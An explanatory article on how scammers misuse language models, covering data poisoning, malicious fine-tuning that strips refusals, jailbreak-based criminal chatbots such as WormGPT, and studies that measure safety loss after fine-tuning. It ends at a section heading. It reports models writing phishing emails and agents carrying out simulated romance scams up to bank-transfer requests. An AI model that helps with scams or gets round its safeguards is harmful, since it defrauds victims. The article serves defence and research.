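# Data poisoning and malicious fine-tuning of language models for scams, and how such attempts are detected

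## How a deployed model can be changed, and by whom

Most language models that companies offer to the public, through apps and programming interfaces, refuse open requests for help with fraud. A scammer can try to change what a model will write. Malicious fine-tuning means training a copy of a finished model further so that it produces harmful content it would otherwise refuse. Data poisoning means placing harmful material in data that someone else's model will learn from. Both methods alter the model itself, unlike a cleverly worded request.

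### How a model learns, and learns to refuse

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a list of millions to more than a trillion numbers. It uses them to calculate, from the text so far, a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one.

Pretraining is by far the largest stage. The developer collects text, much of it from the public web, cleans it with automatic filters and trains the model to predict it token by token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, reports about 22 trillion tokens for some of them. For large commercial models the work can take months, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The resulting model writes fluently but has not yet been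 trained to act as an assistant.

The developer next trains the model on instruction examples, a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as the same prediction training on new material, which mostly draws out and shapes abilities the model already has. Safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, uses both these kinds of examples and human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict which one they would choose. The language model then writes its own answers, and the developer adjusts its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some providers (the companies that run models and control access to them) also use ratings from ordinary users.

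Developers add further training stages as needed. The *K2-Horizon* team found that long training left its small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, so it ran a brief extra stage on examples of that one fault.

Pretraining and instruction training both push down a single quantity, the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1};\,\theta)$$

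Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the tokens of a training text, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text opens with "Your invoice" and continues "is due Friday", and the model gives the three tokens of the continuation probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, so the average loss over the continuation is 0.77. The training program calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly. If, after many such steps, the probability of "Friday" has risen to 0.5 and the other two are unchanged, the average loss has fallen to 0.54.

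The training formula does not measure whether a text is true or honest. A model refuses a request when a refusal is a likely continuation of the text, and fine-tuning on further examples can make that continuation unlikely. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) warned that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals.

### Who can reach the weights

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, and typically takes minutes to hours. People outside the provider can download an open-weight model, which anyone may run and retrain, or pay for a fine-tuning service, where they upload examples and the provider trains and hosts the changed model. Customers of such a service choose the training examples but, as Stanford HAI notes, never handle the weights directly. Both methods change only a copy, so the model that the public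 uses stays as it was.

Conversation does not change a model's weights. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that worked examples in a prompt steer the answer but leave the weights the same. This is also true of a system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's conversation begins) and of any web page the model looks up while answering.

An outsider who wants to alter the model that everybody uses has to get material into the data for a later round of training. This was quicker with systems that learned continuously. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016. Microsoft took it down after less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In both cases, the attackers relied on a released system continuing to update itself.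 If a provider trains in separate runs, an attacker has to wait for the next one.

### Four routes to scam content

NIST classifies attackers by whether they control the queries, the resources a model consults while answering, the model itself, or its training data. Each kind of control gives an attacker a different way to make a model produce scam content.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Do weights change? | Who receives the scam content | Record left for a defender |
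|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | An account, or a downloaded open-weight model | No | The attacker, who passes it on to victims | Prompts, answers and account details in the provider's logs; none with the provider if the attacker runs a downloaded model |
| Retrieval | Control of a page or document that the model will look up | No | Any user whose question brings up that page | The page itself, and any log of which sources went into which answer |
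| Malicious fine-tuning | An account with a fine-tuning service, or a downloaded open-weight model | Yes, in the attacker's copy | The attacker, and anyone to whom the attacker offers the copy | The uploaded examples and the tuned model, if a provider did the training; otherwise often nothing |
| Data poisoning | A way to place material in someone else's training data | Yes, in the model that everyone uses | Potentially every user, if the prompt touches the planted subject or contains a hidden signal | The planted material, if the provider kept the data and can find it; answers that repeat it |

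Where a provider should look for evidence depends on who receives the scam content. When someone uses prompting or malicious fine-tuning, the wrongdoer is usually the provider's customer, and the victims may never use the model. NIST calls this misuse, and the evidence is in accounts, uploads and tuned models. When someone uses retrieval or data poisoning, the provider's customers are the victims, so the provider has to examine its model's inputs and outputs.

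Writers do not always distinguish between retrieval and data poisoning. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, object that "poisoning" alone is too vague, since it can refer to pretraining data, a store of documents for retrieval, a tool description or a model's saved memory. The difference affects clean-up, because a provider can block a bad page from retrieval, but a page that has already shaped the weights keeps its effect after it disappears from the web. The same fake support page can mislead a model that looks it up today and enter the training data of a later one.

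Researchers disagree about how well poison lasts through training. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025), a position paper, argues that material planted at an early stage loses much of its effect by the time the model is released, because later stages use other data and methods that the attacker does not control. But NIST cites research in which backdoors, trained behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular signal, survived further fine-tuning and even safety training. In that research the attacker supplied the whole starting model, which is a much stronger position than that of a scammer with a few web pages.

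### What makes a text a scam

Scam content is text, links, contact details or conversation meant to deceive someone into giving up money, access or personal data. It is difficult to identify because the words alone often do not show whether they are meant to deceive.

Australia's *Scams Prevention Framework Act 2025* defines a scam objectively, as an attempt to engage a consumer where it would be reasonable to conclude that the attempt involves deception and would, if successful, cause loss or harm. A note to the Act lists information that may give a company reasonable grounds for suspicion: web addresses, phone numbers, social media profiles, digital wallets, bank accounts, facts about the suspect, and consumer complaints. The list is open-ended but does not include the wording of the message.

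The same debt reminder, with an amount, a date and an account number, can be honest or fraudulent depending on whether the debt exists and the account belongs to the creditor. *PiMRef* (2025) uses this kind of fact to define a phishing email as one in which the sender poses as someone else to make the recipient act. In one open repository of phishing emails, 90% relied on impersonation in the content and only 10% forged the sender's address. Checking the sender's identity does not work when a fraudster has taken over a real supplier's account, so a defender then needs signals from outside the message, such as a break in the sender's usual pattern.

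Detectors can also make the opposite error and flag legitimate sales emails as phishing. Chakravorty, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP*, built two simple classifiers from a collection of 53,973 emails, and the better one classified 95.41% of the test emails correctly. But it labeled an ordinary weekend-discount email they had written as phishing, with 90.25% confidence. They suggest, among other remedies, flagging only messages that score above 95%, but that threshold would have missed their own example of blatant phishing, which scored 94.09%. A few handmade examples are weak evidence of general error rates. Still, the program removes links and email addresses before classifying an email, which discards much of the information that distinguishes a real shop from an impostor.

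Dating messages are even harder to detect because each one may be harmless. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals court a victim for weeks or months before steering them to a fake investment platform. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, tested three widely used moderation filters on such dialogues, and none were flagged (0.0%). They explain that warm, supportive conversation is "benign in isolation". In the operations they studied, low-level workers do the courting and then hand the victim to a manager, who handles the financial part. A model that does only the courting might never write a request for money. The Australian definition covers "a course of conduct" as well as a single act, but a filter that examines one message at a time can't assess a pattern across messages.

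Language models have also narrowed the gap in style between phishing and legitimate email. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compared vocabularies and found model-written phishing closer to legitimate email than older phishing was. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) attributes the whole difference between a good phishing email and a legitimate one to the sender's intentions. That slightly overstates the case, since the link and the bank account also differ, but a provider whose model drafts the email often has no way to check either.

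Anyone who evaluates a check must decide how to treat doubtful cases. *GuardPhish* (2026) labels a request as phishing whenever its intent is uncertain. A check that follows this rule should flag a larger share of malicious cases (a higher detection rate), but also wrongly flag a larger share of legitimate ones (a higher false positive rate), which affects honest shops and debt collectors. Ranking two checks by detection rate alone is therefore unfair if they treat doubtful cases differently.

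### A pushy sales bot and a stray scam page

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested something close to a shop fine-tuning a model on the sales pitches its customers liked best. Two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, wrote competing pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions. Simulated customers, played by another model in 20 personas, picked the pitches they preferred, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. Although the models were instructed to stay truthful, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen and from 2.28% to 2.60% for Llama. These figures are from the training variant with the larger rise for each model.

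Those increases are small, about half a percentage point at most. The shop in this example wanted sales, and the false claims were a by-product, so its fine-tuning was not malicious. A customer who pays for a feature that does not exist still loses money. If the owner reads the complaints and keeps the bot running because it sells, the case for calling it a scam gets stronger, even though the model's weights have not changed. El and Zou could detect the false claims only because they had the true descriptions to compare them with. A provider that inspects the shop's training file sees many enthusiastic pitches, much like those in an honest shop's file.

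In the other case, a scam page ends up in training data. In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a cryptocurrency, ran the code, and lost about $2,500 because it sent his wallet's private key to a scam site. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to documentation for the fake service, which the scammers had spread across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust. The paper also reports scam links in code that other commercial models wrote for ordinary requests.

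The scammers' pages are data poisoning if they were written so that models would learn from them, and accidental contamination if they were written to fool human programmers and a web crawler happened to collect them. Chen and colleagues believe the scammers wanted both people and AI systems to find the pages. That may be right, but scammers targeting only people would also post on popular developer sites, so the choice of sites does not settle the motive.

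Accidental contamination from scam pages and deliberate poisoning have the same effect on the weights and cause users the same loss, but the defender's task differs. Only a deliberate poisoner has a reason to adapt a page to a provider's data filters. A provider can also find accidental contamination by asking the model ordinary questions, because it shows up in the answers. A poisoner can instead plant a backdoor, through public web pages or examples that outside contractors supply. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) cautions that normal evaluation can miss a backdoor because the model behaves as usual until the triggering signal appears.

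## Establishing which methods scammers use

Most of the cases that providers and investigators have published involve prompting, one of the four routes to scam content. Scammers open ordinary accounts, or buy software that passes their requests to a mainstream model, and ask for translations, profiles and replies. There is much less evidence that scammers retrain models, and most of it comes from a criminal market in which some sellers took the money and delivered nothing.

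### What scammers ask a model to do

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) divides a typical scam into three stages: the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact, such as a text message or an advertisement. The zing stirs up an emotion, such as attraction, excitement about a deal or fear of a legal problem. The sting is the request for money. A single message can contain both the ping and the zing.

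OpenAI applied this scheme to a network it named Date Bait, which posed as a dating agency for men in Indonesia and very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers typed requests by hand in a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and also had one account for OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests automatically.

For the ping, the scammers had ChatGPT write advertisements for an expensive dating and escort service. They paid to run these on social media, targeting Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, offered a menu of women and relationships, and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram.

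The zing took place on Telegram, where the man received both automated replies and messages from human operators using ChatGPT. As the conversation became more romantic and sexual, the receptionist invited him to a fake dating platform, which displayed AI-written messages congratulating clients who did not exist. A new persona, the "mentor", then took over, and its operators used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the man to complete a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last.

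To take victims' money, the scammers invented fees such as "verification deposits". One letter that a scammer shared with ChatGPT demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a data-processing error that had never happened. Once victims had sent all they could, the scammers blocked them. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing how much a final demand might bring in from each target.

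OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on July 31, describes a larger mix of scams. The network, probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time. At the ping stage, its members used ChatGPT to write and translate chats on WhatsApp and Telegram, create social media posts and research material for dating profiles. At the zing stage, they promised "risk-free" investments, used romantic language, asked targets to keep the conversation secret, or warned that a fictional bonus was about to expire. At the sting stage, they told victims to pay a deposit, an activation fee or a fine and to send a screenshot of the transfer. They also generated images of forged passports, legal notices, stock-purchase confirmations and a fake cryptocurrency trading screen, which could make these demands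 more believable.

OpenAI's figures for both networks come from what the scammers typed. Those messages suggest that the Poipet group dealt with hundreds of targets in total, and that Date Bait dealt with hundreds at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify the amounts. Scammers may exaggerate to their bosses, and a provider sees only the part of the work that passes through its model.

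Much of this activity looks harmless out of context. In February OpenAI also described a group that posed as law firms and offered to recover fraud victims' losses. The group had ChatGPT make fake bar-association cards, but most often asked it to translate messages to and from targets. OpenAI concluded that a scam's success depends heavily on how it reaches people, whatever role AI plays. Paid advertisements seem to have mattered a great deal for Date Bait.

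From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 people who had worked inside scam compounds about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Operators pasted in a victim's messages, then copied the answer and sent it. They routinely used the model to polish the tone of drafts, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. In some compounds, managers had begun to hand out collections of prompts that had worked well. Sharing prompts spreads a successful style across a workforce, which is one reason a company might otherwise fine-tune a model.

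### Software that resells mainstream models

Some scammers reach a model through a tool that someone else built. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Telegram bot marketed for romance scams. The bot offered models from several companies. It advertised Claude as the "high EQ model" for emotionally intelligent replies and offered other models for making profile pictures. It had more than 10,000 monthly users, though Anthropic does not say how many of them defrauded anyone. The operators did not need to train their own model because they sold access to existing ones. If an operator like this sends all requests through one API account, the provider sees one customer rather than thousands of scammers.

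C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) examines larger products of the same kind. C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates conflict and security, worked with the news agency AP. Its researchers interviewed scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines to learn which programs they used, then downloaded some and read the code. A translation program called KT covered more than 100 languages through ChatGPT and three other translation services. KT also included a role-play chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users could give the bot information about a profession, which it stored, and it suggested replies in character, so a worker with little schooling could pose as an engineer or a doctor. A developer can build such a feature with stored notes and a system prompt, without fine-tuning.

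CloudSeven, a program for monitoring workers, could connect to more than 20 models and model providers, including Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. C4ADS points out that users who lose access to one model can easily switch to another. A ban by one provider may therefore do little to disrupt such a business, unless the provider also warns the others.

AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, where he used software built on American models. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, traced tens of millions of dollars to scammers who had bought the programs that AP and C4ADS studied. That total covers everything those buyers earned, so it does not show how much the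 AI contributed.

### WormGPT and the market for criminal chatbots

WormGPT is the best-known model supposedly retrained for crime. Its seller advertised it on hacking forums in 2023, and it was reportedly a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an older open-weight model. Dozens of imitators with similar names followed.

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), by a team at Indiana University, is the most detailed study of that early market. The team searched 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023 on nine underground markets and forums, and found 14 chatbot services for sale. They obtained samples of nine of these, and collected 198 free chatbots that people had built for malicious purposes on two public hosting sites. To identify the model behind each service, they read its source code where they had it, and otherwise watched the traffic between their computer and the service.

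| Service | Advertised price | Model behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Fine-tuned model, according to the study | Took payment but sent no access; the seller later announced its closure |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Unknown | Took payment but sent no access |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Still running in March 2024 |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Website shut down |
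| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Traffic named GPT-3.5 | Website shut down |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003, by its own description | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An "uncensored" variant of Meta's Llama 2 | Still running in March 2024 |
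| CodeGPT and MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens each | Jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals | Still running in March 2024 |

Most of the services that worked were thus OpenAI's models under another name. Lin and colleagues classify WolfGPT and Evil-GPT as using "uncensored" models, but both ran on older models on OpenAI's servers. Readers who take "uncensored" to mean "retrained by criminals" will overestimate how much fine-tuning took place. OpenAI ended three of the services in January 2024 by retiring the Davinci models.

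FreedomGPT used an altered model that was already free to download. In *Studying Underground Market for Large Language Models*, Iyer (2024) reports that two services used a Pygmalion model, which its makers had built by fine-tuning a version of Meta's Llama on sexual material. Iyer notes that a ready-made model saves criminals the cost of collecting data and training their own.

Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments made to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses between July 20 and September 12, 2023. They paid for access themselves but never received it, and other buyers complained of the same thing. The payments show demand for a chatbot without restrictions, but they are little evidence of the model's quality.

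The services that did work varied considerably in quality. Lin and colleagues gave each one 31 malicious requests, three times each. WolfGPT could write readable phishing emails that got past a commercial spam filter, and EscapeGPT produced a working phishing page that detection tools missed. Most of the others were poor at building phishing pages. Of all 212 services and free chatbots, 93.4% offered malicious code, 41.5% phishing emails and 17.5% scam websites. The market was mainly for would-be hackers and offered little to romance scammers who needed fluent, friendly conversation.

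Later findings suggest that the market split in two. Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, tried to buy FraudGPT and received a login that did not work. The seller then asked for more cryptocurrency for a "crack" of the login page. Talos concludes that many criminals have gone back to misusing mainstream models, because sellers cheat them and the better uncensored models need expensive hardware.

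Other criminals set up downloaded models themselves. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Testing each of the site's hundreds of thousands of models would take too long, so they mapped how models descend from one another and which datasets their makers trained them on. A program then used what was known about related models to estimate which ones were likely to lack safeguards. It flagged 11,598 of the 17,104 models on the map. The researchers tested a random sample of 84 flagged models, and all were uncensored.

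The total includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that its developer released without moderation and that has been downloaded more than 19 million times. Most people who download it are presumably not criminals. Criminal forums provide less evidence, but it is more direct. On three forums, the researchers found 32 listings about uncensored models and saw experienced users teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT. The listings mostly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Fraud was not among the four activities the study covered, so its findings show that retrained models are easy to get, but not that scam groups rely on them.

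### How often mainstream models write phishing text

A scammer has less reason to retrain a model that will already help with a scam. In *Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs*, Çetin, Birinci and colleagues tested whether six set-ups of well-known models would write phishing emails in August 2024. They wrote seven direct requests, most of which made the purpose fairly plain, and six that hid it behind a believable work task, and sent each request ten times.

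| Model and means of access | Complied with direct requests (of 70) | Complied with disguised requests (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, API | 14% | 97% |
| Gemini, website | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, API | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, website | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B, downloaded | 86% | 87% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, downloaded | 100% | 100% |

Overall, the models complied with 68% of the direct requests and 97% of the disguised ones. Gemini's two rows differ greatly for direct requests, which suggests that a provider's settings and filters can matter as much as the model's training.

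A model that complies with a request for a phishing email does not always produce a usable one. GPT-4o's API wrote emails in response to 50 direct requests, but only 14 contained a link or button, and none tried to create urgency or a fear of loss. However, Çetin and colleagues checked for the features of old-fashioned phishing, including a generic greeting. A well-researched email that addresses the victim by name would lack that feature and be more dangerous as a result.

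All six set-ups are now several model generations old, so their percentages are out of date. The newest evidence suggests that leading models now refuse much more strongly, at least when the task is an entire scam. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) had AI agents attempt romance scams in a simulated online environment. The frontier models' safeguards held, and very small models were not capable enough to run a scam by themselves. Moderately sized open models were capable enough and did not refuse. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) reports that the study covered 19 models. In 21 of the 190 runs (11.1%), the agent got as far as emailing a request for a bank transfer with payment details, and all 21 used open models.

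This finding is compatible with what the networks banned by OpenAI did, because the tasks were different. In the simulation, a model was asked to carry out a scam from beginning to end, which gave it many chances to recognise the scam. The workers in Cambodia asked for a translation or a warmer reply and did the rest themselves. A model that always refuses to run a whole scam can therefore still help with most of its parts.

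The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for an API. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher estimate that agents running on moderately sized open models would cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. If they are right, cost is no longer much of an obstacle, and scam groups have a reason to move to downloaded models.

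### Why the published cases lack fine-tuning

None of the operations described above involved a scam group using a commercial fine-tuning service. They come from a limited number of reports, so a documented case may exist elsewhere. Scammers may not need fine-tuning, or they may be using it without providers noticing or reporting it.

There is good evidence that scammers can succeed without tampering with a model. Mainstream models translate, polish text and hold friendly conversations for anyone. Gressel and colleagues tested how far prompting alone could go. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two ordinary commercial models, with a detailed prompt, summaries of earlier chats and software to make its timing more human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install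 a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% of the volunteers and the human partners with 18%. The volunteers also reported more trust in the agent.

The experiment was small, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not practised scammers. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. It still shows that a commercial model can win a stranger's trust over several days without fine-tuning. Scammers who fine-tune through a provider must also upload examples of the scam to the company best placed to recognise them, whereas they can download an uncensored model for free.

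One reason to think scammers may be fine-tuning models undetected is that providers learned of known operations from outsiders. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead on the Poipet network, and an independent researcher pointed Anthropic to the Telegram bot. AP (2026) reports that OpenAI banned three accounts after AP's journalists shared their findings. The companies might have caught all of these eventually, and OpenAI and Google told AP that they have robust programs against scammers. But if providers need outside help to spot conversations about fake investments, they could also miss a training file full of friendly chat. They also may not be looking very hard. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State, told AP that companies in the United States currently face no penalty for facilitating scams and so have little reason to spend money on preventing them.

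Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), whose cases include a network of fake dating apps, describes its selection as the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. A scam group caught with a fine-tuned model would probably be novel enough to include, so it is somewhat less likely that providers are withholding such cases, though a company might hesitate to disclose a weakness in a product it sells. This reasoning doesn't rule out cases that nobody caught.

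Outside investigators also have a limited view. C4ADS found that SCRM Champion, a program for messaging targets on 15 platforms, used OpenAI's models, but the researchers couldn't see which ones because of encryption. They therefore couldn't have told a fine-tuned model from a standard one.

The interviews are the best check on all this because they do not depend on what providers detect or disclose. Gressel and colleagues interviewed managers and AI specialists as well as ordinary workers. They list face-swapping, language tools and small trials of automation as uses of AI, but do not mention fine-tuned models. For romance and investment scams up to 2025, lack of need is therefore the better explanation.

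If commercial fine-tuning for scams exists, the companies that build software for scammers are a likely place to find it. They employ programmers, already pay for API access, and store large numbers of real conversations that could serve as training examples.

A provider with limited staff should therefore prioritize monitoring accounts, especially those of API customers who pass on requests from many other people. Checks on fine-tuning jobs should get a smaller share of the budget for now, but they should still get some, because one tuned model can serve thousands of users and scammers change their methods as prices change. Providers could also reduce the uncertainty about scammers' methods by publishing how many fine-tuning jobs they reject or shut down for fraud, even if the number is zero.

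## Measuring how much safety training survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, and it sometimes weakens them unintentionally. Researchers have measured the loss since 2023. Their figures range from almost no change to more than 80 percentage points, depending on the model, the training material and how they counted harmful answers.

### Counting harmful answers

Researchers start with a set of requests, often a few hundred, that a model should refuse. They give these requests to the original model and to a fine-tuned copy. A judge, usually another language model with written scoring rules, labels each answer as harmful or not. Researchers measure the loss of safety as the increase in the share of harmful answers from the original model to the copy.

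Suppose the test has 200 requests. The original model refuses all of them and the tuned copy gives 60 harmful answers, so the true rate of harmful answers rises from 0% to 30%. The judge, however, catches only 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 10 of the original model's 200 refusals. For the tuned copy, it flags 54 of the 60 harmful answers and 7 of the 140 harmless ones, or 61 in total. The measured rate rises from 5% to 30.5%, an increase of 25.5 points instead of 30.

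Researchers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers the judge flagged, $s$ is the share of harmful answers it catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. For the tuned copy, this gives (0.305 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.30, the true figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) advises estimating $s$ and $f$ from a sample of answers that people have labeled.

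A judge may also make different errors on the two models, because fine-tuning changes a model's style as well as its willingness to help. If both models refused every request, but the judge wrongly flagged 5% of the original's answers and 15% of the copy's, the copy would seem 10 points more harmful. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says researchers need to justify applying the same error rates to both models.

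Some researchers search the answers for stock refusal phrases instead of using a judge. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that this method undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by an amount that depends on each model's style. Missed refusals are counted as harmful answers, so the method can exaggerate how much safety training was lost.

### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

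Much of the later research builds on *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests for the paper, 30 for each of 11 kinds of activity that OpenAI and Meta prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmful-answer rate was the share of answers that scored 5.

Ten openly harmful training examples raised that rate from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The training cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, ten examples raised the rate from 0.3% to 50.0%, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3%. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had not just memorized a few bad answers. In their policy brief for Stanford HAI, the researchers concluded that the training removed guardrails on the models' existing capabilities and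 did not add new ones.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety training, though less. Qi and colleagues used two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The Llama model's rate rose from less than 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions could therefore weaken its refusals without noticing.

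These percentages depend heavily on the judge. When the researchers sorted 400 answers into harmful and harmless themselves, they agreed closely with GPT-4 (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but on the full five-point scale they agreed only moderately (0.54). OpenAI's moderation filter flagged only 10.3% of the answers from the GPT-3.5 Turbo model trained on ten harmful examples, against GPT-4's 88.8%, because such filters mainly detect toxic or explicit language. The phrase search overcounted harmful answers from the Alpaca model, at 44.6% against GPT-4's 31.8%.

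### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Both of those models are long outdated, but newer ones have not held up much better. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialized sub-networks, called experts. Fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples raised the rate of unsafe answers in the five larger models they tested from 1–7% to 67–84%. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had the highest rate after fine-tuning.

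Microsoft (2026) reports that training on a single request reliably undid the safety training of 15 open-weight models. Fine-tuning can also remove the guardrails of closed models. *Illusory Safety* (2025) found this in the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then let customers fine-tune.

In the largest test of fine-tuning on harmless data, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five ordinary datasets. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Across most of these tests, two judge models from different developers gave the same label to 98.7% of the answers, but no person checked the labels.

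The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. In the main part of the study, Cao and colleagues trained seven models three times on each dataset. General instructions weakened refusals by at least 10 points in all 21 runs with Alpaca, 18 of 21 with Dolly and 15 of 21 with a set of coding instructions. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions usually changed the rate by a few points, except in OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points.

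Results also varied by chance, with repeat runs on the same model and data differing by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. A company that fine-tunes a model twice on the same file may get one version that passes a safety test and another that fails it.

Studies differ on whether fine-tuning on mathematics weakens a model's safety training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after tuning on a set of school math problems, but Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B still refused harmful requests after tuning on the same set. The two teams trained and tested the model separately, so whether a dataset is harmless probably depends on how it is used. A provider therefore can't safely exempt a whole category of customer data, such as mathematics, from checks.

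The table shows a selection of the results.

| Study | Model | Training material | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 500 harmful examples | 2% | 84% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 500 harmful examples | 7% | 79% |
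| Kim and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 500 harmful examples | 1% | 67% |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Ordinary instructions | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% |
| Cao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Ordinary instructions | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary instructions | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% |
| Cao and colleagues | Ministral-8B | Ordinary instructions | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% |

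The three teams used different requests and judges, so small differences between their rows mean little. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appears in two studies, harmful examples did several times as much damage as ordinary instructions, a gap too large to attribute to differences in method. The Ministral row shows that an innocent customer can end up with a model as compliant as a maliciously tuned one. Weakened refusals therefore show a provider that a tuned model is unsafe, but do not establish that the customer intended harm.

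None of these figures concerns the leading commercial models of late 2026.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

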